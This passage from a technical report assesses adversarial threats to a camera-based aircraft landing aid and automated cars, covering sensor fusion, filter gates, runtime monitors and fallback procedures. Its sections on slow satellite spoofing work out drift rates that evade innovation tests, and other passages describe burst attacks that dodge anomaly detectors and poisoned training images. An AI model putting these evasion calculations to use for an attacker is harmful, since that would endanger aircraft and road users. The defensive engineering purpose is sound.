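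A simulator can replace this rough calculation. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) connected a camera-based landing system to a simulated twin-engine aircraft and used a program to search for cases that violated their landing requirements. They checked the requirements against real flight data. To assess an attack, the developer could feed the measured corner errors into such a simulation and search for the timing that causes the worst deviation from the approach path.

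### Satellite spoofing against sensor fusion

Combining sensors makes most attacks harder because the attacker must also overcome the correct measurements from the other sensors. How much harder depends on how heavily the filter weights each sensor, and these weights change during a journey.

Suppose an automated car's lidar position has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and its satellite position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The filter that combines them gives the satellite measurement a gain of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.25), or about 4%, so a false satellite position one metre to the side moves the estimate by 4 centimetres. On a stretch of road with few features, the standard deviation of the lidar position might rise to 2 metres. The gain is then 94%, and the same false position moves the estimate by 94 centimetres.

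FusionRipper, which Shen and colleagues described in 2020, is a spoofing attack on satellite positioning. According to Zhang and colleagues, it begins with small errors and increases them when the satellite position can outweigh more reliable sensors. It forced vehicles off the road in tests that combined several sensors. Zhang and colleagues consider the need to spoof continuously the attacker's main practical difficulty. A spoofer can also evade sensor fusion by keeping the false track consistent with the vehicle's motion and the road network, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*.

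The landing aircraft is similarly vulnerable before its camera comes into range. If spoofing shifts the height by 1 metre per second for 20 seconds and the filter follows, the estimate is 20 metres off when the first camera measurement arrives. That measurement is correct, but it lies outside the 13-metre gate, so the filter discards it. If the camera's standard deviation at that distance is 10 metres, the gate widens to about 32 metres and the filter accepts the measurement, but moves its estimate only 14% of the way towards it. The developer should test this case on the complete navigation system, because separate tests of the receiver and the camera would not reveal the problem.

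Khan and colleagues simulated an attack on two sensors at once. An infrared laser aimed at the camera and false lidar points together produced an object that the fusion software accepted with high confidence. They call the threat practical, but a digital simulation cannot show that an attacker could align both signals on a moving car. Zhang and colleagues review earlier work in which one group built a physical object that both camera and lidar missed. Another group changed only the lidar data, placing false points where they dominated the combined result.

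Timing is another weakness. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in a recorded driving scene, a widely used fusion network missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. When they changed the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, the software predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. These were single demonstrations on recorded data, but they show that an assessment limited to false objects would be incomplete.

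### How far laboratory results carry over

Researchers who doubt the practical threat can cite the attacks on commercial cars, which failed in 28 of 30 cases. Zhang and colleagues also note that weather, distance and movement reduce an attacker's precision, and that tracking software ignores many brief errors. One research team found it much harder to sustain a prediction error over six images than to cause it in one.

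Complete driving systems also contain ordinary safeguards that researchers leave out. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, smooths the paths of other vehicles and does not predict the movement of parked cars, so a published attack that relied on a false prediction for a parked car would fail against it.

Researchers have carried out the lidar attacks on real sensors and vehicles, and one of these attacks works at normal town speeds. Two of the sticker attacks were more reliable on a commercial car than the original papers suggested. Aircraft encounter satellite navigation spoofing in ordinary service.

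Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. An average success rate over many products is a reasonable estimate of how often an old attack will work on a system chosen at random, but a poor one for an attacker who can buy or rent the target and experiment. Such an attacker who tried the six stop sign patterns on the car that the stickers fooled would have found two that worked every time, regardless of the average across all cars.

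If published attacks fail against a product, that is also only limited evidence that it would resist an attack designed for it. For the landing camera, the developer should report the results of existing attacks separately from those of a test team that knows the system and has a fixed amount of time to defeat it. If the team fails, the result supports the claim that the system resists attackers with similar resources. A stronger claim would need a proof or a defence that does not depend on the network.

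### What defences cost and how attackers adapt

Adversarial training, the retraining on altered images that EASA suggests, takes roughly eight times as much computing as ordinary training if each search for an image that fools the network takes seven steps and each step needs about as much computing as an ordinary training step. It also often reduces accuracy on normal images. The network becomes resistant mainly to the kinds of change used in training, so training on small pixel changes may not help much against an attack with a lamp.

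Attackers can adapt to a defence once they know how it works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine newly published defences for image classifiers. They designed attacks for each defence, completely defeating six and partly defeating a seventh. Many of those defences had made the classifier's errors harder to find without removing them. A supplier's claim that its network resists "known attacks" is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the test team knew how the defence worked.

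Lidar fingerprints also largely stopped one removal attack, but Sato and colleagues then designed another that worked against them. A more complex fingerprint would need more laser pulses, which Sato and colleagues say could endanger people's eyes or shorten the sensor's range, so manufacturers cannot simply keep strengthening the fingerprint.

Input checks test whether measurements are consistent with each other. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) compare the movement implied by successive satellite positions with the movement measured on board. A neural network then tracks the difference over time, because each position may be plausible on its own during a slow attack. On one data set, it detected both transitions to spoofing within four sampling steps. This is encouraging, but two detections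 out of two are statistically consistent with a true detection rate as low as 22%.

Nagata and colleagues similarly use inertial measurements to detect lidar spoofing and reduce the drift it causes. An attacker who knows about either check can try to keep the error within the uncertainty of the onboard sensors, but doing so limits how fast the false position can move.

False alarms are the main drawback of input checks. The landing camera processes about 1,740 images during its 87 seconds of guidance. If a check wrongly rejects one image in 10,000 and every rejection ends guidance, about 16% of approaches lose guidance, compared with a limit of 0.1%. Waiting for several rejections in a row before ending guidance would reduce false alarms, but it would also give an attacker more time. Attackers have used this delay before, as in the projector attack Zhang and colleagues describe, which switches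 on only in short bursts to avoid anomaly detectors.

Certified bounds avoid the contest with adaptive attackers, within their limits. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. In its simplest form, the answer cannot change as long as the attacker's total change to the image is smaller than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

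Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the proportion of noisy copies that give the same answer (strictly, a lower confidence limit on that proportion), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.

With noise of 4 grey levels and 99% agreement, r is about 9.3. A pattern that changes 400 pixels by 100 grey levels each has a total change of 2,000, more than 200 times the bound. To cover it, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 860 grey levels on a scale of only 256. The method also requires a lot of computing, since 1,000 copies of each image at 20 images a second would require 20,000 runs of the network every second. For the landing camera, these certified bounds are useful against small digital changes but not against objects beside the runway. Other methods certify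 resistance to patches, but they assume a maximum patch size that an attacker can exceed.

### An assessment sheet for the landing aircraft

The sheet below uses the illustrative scores from the feasibility table and scores two further attacks on the same scale. Severity ratings are for daylight conditions with a pilot who can take over.

| Attack | Access and knowledge | Feasibility | Effect on the runway detector | Effect after tracking and fusion | Severity | Action |
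|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light into the lens | Ground near the approach; none | High | Markings disappear in the glare | Short extrapolation, then announced loss | Minor | Test that the warning arrives in time |
| Slow spoofing before camera range | Ground near the approach; flight path | Medium | None | Filter rejects or underweights the correct camera position | Hazardous | Change the design and test the complete system |
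| Spoofing combined with bright light | As above, with precise timing | Low | Runway lost | False satellite position remains without a camera check | Hazardous | Withdraw guidance when no independent check remains |
| Pattern tailored to the network | Ground near the runway; network weights | Very low, but high after publication | Runway appears 5 pixels too narrow | Height estimate about 11 metres too high | Hazardous | Test with a team that knows the network |
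| Poisoned training images | Data supplier; training process | Very low | Wrong corners when a chosen marking appears | Steady error that the gate may accept | Hazardous | Check data sources and labels; control access |

Slow spoofing should come first because its effect is hazardous, its feasibility is medium, and it requires no knowledge of the neural network. Adversarial training would not reduce this risk, since the detector works correctly throughout the attack. The bright light is easier to produce, but its effect remains minor only if the system reliably reports the loss.

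The tailored pattern is harder to rate. Its very low rating depends largely on the weights staying secret and on the work needed to develop the pattern. But every delivered aircraft contains a copy of the weights, and one published pattern might work on the whole fleet. It would be prudent to design for the rating that would apply once a pattern is published, even though nobody appears to have demonstrated such an attack on a runway detector.

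The developer should keep the images from these tests and run them on every new version of the network, alongside the adversarial cases that EASA expects under LM-13. The manufacturer should also review the sheet when somebody publishes a relevant attack, the network's weights leak, or the aircraft gets a new sensor. A change from advisory guidance to an autopilot also requires a review, because the severity ratings are based on a pilot who can notice and ignore a wrong display.

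## Combining sensors, monitoring in operation and falling back

Defending the landing aircraft against slow spoofing depends on how the system compares its sensors, which outputs it rejects and what takes over afterwards. These functions must also handle ordinary problems, such as glare or an unfamiliar runway.

### How a filter tests a measurement

The filter's gate works by testing the innovation, the difference between a measurement and its prediction, against the spread that the designers expect:

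$$\nu = z - H\hat{x}, \qquad S = HPH^{\mathsf T} + R, \qquad d^2 = \nu^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} \nu$$

Here z is the measurement, x̂ is the predicted state and H converts that state into the measured quantity. P is the uncertainty of the prediction, R is the uncertainty of the measurement, and S is the expected spread of the innovation ν. If the designers' assumptions hold, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each measured quantity. The filter rejects the measurement when d² exceeds a threshold, which the designers set from the false alarm rate they can accept. For a single quantity, a threshold of 9 rejects about 1 good measurement in 370. For a three-dimensional position, a threshold of 16.3 rejects 1 in 1,000.

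Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 metres for the predicted height and 2 metres for the satellite height. S is then 4.25, and the filter rejects any satellite height more than 6.2 metres from the prediction.

A slow drift can pass this test because the estimate follows it. The filter's gain K is 0.25/4.25 here, or about 6%. If the false height shifts by u metres per update, the innovation settles at about u/K. With one update per second and a shift of 1 metre per second, the innovation grows towards 17 metres, so the test rejects the signal after about eight seconds, when the estimate is only 1.5 metres off. With a shift of 0.1 metres per second, the innovation settles at 1.7 metres, less than its normal standard deviation. After three minutes the filter has accepted almost every measurement and its height is about 16 metres wrong. A real filter can do worse because it also estimates velocity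 and inertial errors, and may adjust those estimates to fit the drift.

A passed test is weak evidence that the signal is genuine. *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019), which covers spoofed drones, takes a pass to mean only that there is not enough evidence of an attack.

Averaging the innovations makes a slow drift easier to detect, because the noise cancels over time while the drift remains. In the example, the average of 30 innovations has a standard deviation of 0.38 metres, compared with 2.06 for a single innovation. A minute into the slow drift, the average has reached about 1.6 metres, more than four standard deviations, and the false height has moved by 6 metres. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) notes that designers can add this averaging without changing the filter, but also reports that an earlier averaging method took 15 seconds to detect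 a drift of 5 metres per second, by which time the false position had moved 75 metres. Another method, with cheap inertial sensors, took three minutes, about twice as long as the landing camera's whole guidance phase.

Lowering the threshold speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes a test in which strong spoofing reliably pushed the innovations of three phones above the threshold. The innovations also rose when signals were weak or reflected off surroundings. Sabir and colleagues divide the disagreement between satellite and onboard motion estimates by its normal variation, which they can adjust for signal quality. This reduces false alarms in poor reception, but it also allows larger spoofing errors to go undetected there.

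### Checking the runway's corners against each other

A similar test can find a misplaced runway corner without any other sensor. Valentin and colleagues adapted it from the check that satellite receivers use to find a faulty range:

1. The network marks the four corners and reports an uncertainty for each.
2. Conventional software finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit the corners best.
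3. It calculates where the runway's surveyed corners should then appear in the image.
4. It divides the remaining differences by the reported uncertainties and adds up their squares.

Four corners give eight image coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns, so the test has two degrees of freedom. A threshold of 13.8 would reject 1 good image in 1,000 if the errors followed the assumed distribution.

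Valentin and colleagues simulated a detector that places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The test statistic clearly separated these cases from the normal ones, but the fault was artificial and very large. The test also cannot detect errors that fit another possible view of the same runway. If the whole runway appears an eighth too small, all four corners are consistent with an aircraft that is farther away, so there is no discrepancy for the test to measure.

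The result also depends on the reported uncertainties. Good images fail if the uncertainties are too small, and bad ones pass if they are too large. On the validation images, the uncertainties needed to be about 20% larger. On unfamiliar images, the network may report high confidence in a severe error, so a system that relies on the network's uncertainty needs a separate check of the input.

### Monitors for the learned component

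EASA expects a learned system to indicate the confidence level of its output and to monitor that level in operation. The system must also monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and whether its outputs stay within the expected performance.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compares three types of runtime monitor on a runway detector:

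- An ODD monitor checks the stated operating limits. This one used the aircraft's position and attitude to reject images from outside a permitted cone of approaches.
- An OOD monitor compares the image with the training images. This one measured brightness, saturation, the variety of pixel values and the amount of edges, and rejected images with a value in the extreme tails of the training data, such as the outer 1%.
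- A model-scope monitor examines the network's internal values. The developers recorded the ranges that these values take during correct detections, and the monitor rejected detections outside them.

The researchers used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen in training. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images, counting missed runways, false detections and boxes that overlapped the runway too little. The table shows the published results as shares of the images the detector got wrong and of those it got right.

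| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Good images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught about half of the errors, but the images they accepted were hardly more reliable than before. Rejecting images at random would have left the error rate at 20.2%. However, the test set contained images from outside the approach cone, which the ODD monitor should reject even when the detector is right. The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems, but the monitors were simple and were tested on single images, so better results are probably possible.

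Performance varied greatly with the disturbance. Under the mildest added noise, the OOD monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of all images. Under a medium distortion resembling frosted glass, the detector was wrong on 39% of images and the OOD monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. A developer should therefore measure each monitor separately under every disturbance in the test plan, including drops on the lens.

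Processing an image before it reaches the monitor can hide a problem. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) note in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, that software can brighten a very dark image to the normal level without restoring the lost detail. The monitor should therefore measure brightness before this correction. They also cite a Google system that screens for eye disease, which had trouble in service when image conditions changed.

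Changing a monitor's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Suppose a monitor's score averages 0 on good approaches and 3 on bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 2 misses 16% of bad approaches and rejects 2.3% of good ones. A threshold of 3 misses 50% of bad approaches and rejects 0.13% of good ones. To miss only 1 bad approach in 100 while rejecting 1 good one in 1,000, the averages would have to be 5.4 standard deviations apart. Even that rejection rate would use up the landing aircraft's whole allowance for lost guidance.

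### When one cause defeats both the network and its monitor

Suppose the runway detector is dangerously wrong on 1 approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those errors. If the misses are independent of the cause of the error, misleading guidance gets past the monitor on 1 approach in 100,000.

Now suppose that in a tenth of the errors, the same cause also defeats the monitor. Low sun, for example, might wash out the runway markings and leave the monitor's measurements looking normal. With p as the detector's error rate, m as the monitor's ordinary miss rate and β as the share of errors with a common cause, the rate is

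$$p\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,m] = 10^{-3} \times [0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01] \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

That is about 1 approach in 9,200, or 11 times the rate for independent failures. Improving the monitor's ordinary miss rate tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, would lower the rate only to about 1 in 9,900. Cutting the share of errors with a common cause from a tenth to a hundredth would instead lower it to about 1 in 50,000.

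The aircraft's safety budget assumed the better monitor, independent misses and a pilot who overlooks 1 in 20 of the remaining errors. If a tenth of the errors had a common cause, the network would exceed its share of that budget by a factor of about 100.

Tests with artificial errors do not measure β, because when a developer moves the detected corners in a clear image, nothing in the scene interferes with the monitor. Showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1 genuine error in 100, for whatever reason, takes about 300 genuine errors without a miss. A detector that errs on 1 approach in 1,000 needs about 300,000 approaches to produce them. It is therefore better to choose a monitor that fails for different reasons from the detector than to keep refining one that uses the same image. If the runway database places the whole runway 30 metres too far to one side, the corner test passes, but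 a comparison with the satellite position would show the error.

### Jamming removes the check on the camera

Comparing the camera with satellite navigation helps only while the satellite signals are not jammed. If this comparison misses 1 in 100 of the errors that pass the image monitor above, misleading guidance remains on about 1 approach in 920,000 with satellite reception and 1 in 9,200 without it. If a quarter of approaches take place under jamming, roughly the share of Baltic flights affected in April 2025, the average is about 1 in 36,000, and the jammed approaches account for 97% of the risk. This average understates the risk for an aircraft based where jamming is constant.

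The filter also gives the camera more weight under jamming. With good satellite reception, the predicted height in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A camera height with a standard deviation of 2 metres then moves the estimate by 6% of the difference between the two heights, and the filter rejects differences above 6.2 metres. If the standard deviation of the prediction grows to 10 metres while the inertial unit works alone, the filter moves the estimate by 96% of the difference and accepts differences of up to 31 metres. A camera error of 20 metres, which the filter would have rejected with good reception, then shifts the estimated height by about 19 metres.

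Jamming that disables satellite navigation can also compromise the operational design domain (ODD) monitor. If the monitor relies on satellites for the distance to the runway, jamming leaves it with only the camera's own estimate to check the camera against.

The designer can add a source that fails for different reasons. A barometric altimeter doesn't depend on satellites or light, although a wrong pressure setting shifts its height reading. A radar altimeter times a radio echo from the ground and is more accurate close to the runway, but it measures the height above whatever terrain lies below. Neither detects a sideways error, such as lining up with the taxiway instead of the runway. In daylight the pilot can check for this. An aircraft without a pilot should abandon the approach during jamming unless its remaining checks meet the budget on their own.

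### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance uses simpler functions, which the developer can verify by conventional methods, to supervise a complex one. The best-known standard is ASTM F3269. Cima and colleagues describe the 2017 edition, which applies to drones. A safety monitor watches the complex function, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function if a limit is about to be exceeded. If the developer has assured the monitor, switch and recovery function to the required standard, the complex function may need less evidence of its own.

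In one example, a neural network keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. A monitor can stop the aircraft if GPS and inertial navigation show that it is too far to one side, if the network's output differs significantly from that of a conventional vision program, or if an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags the image. The design does not rely on the OOD detector for safety, because that detector is also a learned component.

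A taxiing aircraft can simply brake, but a landing aircraft has to go around, and it needs height to do so. On a 3° approach at 70 knots, the aircraft descends at about 1.9 metres per second. If the monitor takes two seconds to react and the pilot three, the aircraft loses 9 metres before the climb begins. At the end of the camera's range, 0.3 nautical miles out, the correct path is about 29 metres above the threshold. If misleading guidance has already put the aircraft 10 metres too low, only about 10 metres remain in which to stop the descent. The detection time in the monitor's specification should come from this calculation.

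Cima and colleagues doubt that runtime assurance can replace evidence about the network. A monitor may have to be as complex as the function it supervises to recognise danger, and switching can introduce unexpected behaviour. Even a perfect monitor could only report the network's failures, not make it do its job. They want the network, its filter and its OOD monitor to meet a high assurance level together, and they would not lower that level because an outside safety monitor is present. Daedalean sells learned avionics and had an interest in that conclusion, but the runway experiment supports it, because a monitor that has to reject 39% of good images cannot make up for a poor detector.

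According to the report, EASA does not recognise the 2017 standard as an acceptable means of compliance. ASTM published a new edition in 2021 that covers aircraft systems generally. A developer can use this architecture, but should agree with EASA beforehand on how much credit it will receive. The case is strongest for a conventional monitor that only removes the landing camera's guidance, because the pilot can then go around without the camera.

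### How long an inertial unit can bridge a gap

An inertial unit is the obvious fallback because nobody can jam it. A good airliner unit may drift by up to 2 nautical miles an hour, or about 1 metre per second. The table shows how long that drift would take to reach different horizontal limits.

| Horizontal limit | Time at 2 nautical miles an hour |
|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile | 30 minutes |
| 0.3 nautical miles | 9 minutes |
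| 40 metres | 39 seconds |
| 10 metres | 10 seconds |

The same unit can therefore take an airliner through a jammed area and still be inadequate for landing.

An hourly rate is a rough guide to short gaps, because the error depends mostly on the state of the unit when the gap begins. Initial errors in position (e₀) and velocity (v) add to the effect of a constant accelerometer error a:

$$e(t) = e_0 + v\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,t^2$$

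With errors of 2 metres in position, 0.1 metres per second in velocity and 0.01 metres per second squared in acceleration, the aircraft's position error reaches a 10-metre limit after about 31 seconds. That is long enough to cover a few seconds of glare, but not the 87 seconds of camera guidance.

Spoofing shortens the time further. If a false drift of 1 metre per second has entered the filter's velocity estimate, that error remains after the satellites are rejected and adds 10 metres of position error in 10 seconds. Designers can avoid this by running a second inertial solution that takes no satellite corrections, or by storing earlier states and returning to one from before the attack. Both methods need a sensor good enough to navigate unaided for a while, which the small aircraft may not have.

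Aircraft normally stabilise inertial height with a barometric altimeter, because an inertial unit that overestimates its height also underestimates gravity, which makes the height error grow.

### Recording and detecting change after approval

EASA's Issue 2 requires the applicant to identify the data to record for continuous safety assessment and to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. Recording should start by the time the system starts operating. The recording must contain enough data to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during a deviation and, where possible, before it. A crash-protected recorder is needed for accident investigation but not for routine monitoring.

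For the landing aircraft, a useful record would include camera images, detected corners, reported uncertainties, innovations, satellite signal strengths, every monitor decision and the pilot's response. The manufacturer should also save a random sample of ordinary approaches and compare the camera's output with an accurate position calculated afterwards. Saving images only when a monitor rejects something would take less storage, but the record would then omit the errors that the monitor missed.

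Boeing's monitoring software on 886 aircraft has shown that a fleet can provide a lot of information about interference. No one seems to have published comparable data for monitors of learned landing aids, so the monitors' miss rates in service are unknown.

Inputs can change gradually after approval, for example when the fleet moves to a region with different runways. Tracking how often the OOD monitor flags an approach can reveal a problem long before the error count does. Suppose the monitor flagged 1% of approaches during approval and the fleet flies 3,000 approaches a month. The manufacturer should expect about 30 flags a month, with a standard deviation of 5.5, so 60 flags would be a clear reason to investigate. Dangerous errors are much harder to track. At 1 per 1,000 approaches, the fleet would have 3 a month on average, and it would have 6 or more in about one month in twelve by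 chance alone.

Concept drift occurs when the correct answer changes although the inputs look familiar. For example, a white line stops marking the lane when temporary yellow markings replace it. A monitor that only compares images with the training data may miss such a change. The draft UNECE document on AI in vehicles lists concept drift and limited failure detection as operational risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

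Carmakers face similar duties. Draft guidance on the new UN rules for automated driving, described by GlobalAutoRegs, covers safety monitoring after deployment. One proposed revision separates indicators of the vehicle's safety from indicators of whether the manufacturer's safety management works. In the United States, the road safety regulator NHTSA can open a defect investigation over incidents without a crash, so manufacturers should analyse near misses as well as the crashes they must report.

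### Retesting after a model update

Retraining can improve a detector's average performance and still introduce new failures. Suppose the old network fails on 3 of 3,000 stored approaches, and the new one fails on 2 that the old one handled correctly. The update has reduced the total number of failures but made the detector worse on those two approaches. The developer should compare the versions approach by approach and explain every new failure before release.

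The monitors need retesting too. A model-scope monitor uses ranges recorded from the old network's internal values, which may not apply to the new one. An OOD monitor calibrated on the old training data may reject conditions that the new network has learned. The developer must also recheck the reported uncertainties, because the filter and the corner test depend on them. Changing only a monitor's threshold requires fewer tests, but it still changes the rates of missed errors and false alarms in the safety assessment.

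In its September paper, EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, and advises authorities to ask how a company detects and manages data drift, degraded performance and incidents after deployment. A manufacturer could run a new network in shadow operation before using it for guidance. A retrained landing detector will probably need EASA's approval as a design change, so the manufacturer should agree on the retests with EASA while the original approval is in progress. Otherwise it may have to negotiate them while an urgent fix is waiting.

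### What the crew does

EASA points out that placing a person in the loop is not enough. A pilot cannot diagnose a disagreement between three sensors during an 87-second approach, so each alert should lead to one action. The procedures below are an example for a daytime approach.

| Situation | System response | Pilot's action |
|---|---|---|
| Interference expected or detected before the approach | Shows which checks are unavailable | Decides before 2 nautical miles whether the approach is permitted without satellites |
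| Satellites lost, camera working | Continues only if the remaining checks meet the budget | Confirms alignment with the correct runway by eye |
| Camera output rejected | Bridges a few seconds, then removes guidance | Lands visually if already stable, otherwise goes around |
| Sensors disagree and the system cannot identify the faulty one | Removes guidance at once | Goes around |
| Aircraft has left the interference | Restores a source only after it passes its checks again | Verifies position, date and time before the next approach |

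Crews should practise these cases in a simulator, including one where the display is wrong and no alert appears. The simulator scenarios in the European action plan are not due until 2028, so an operator that starts before then may need its own. After each event, the pilot should report the time, place and effects, because the recorder cannot show what the pilot saw through the windscreen.
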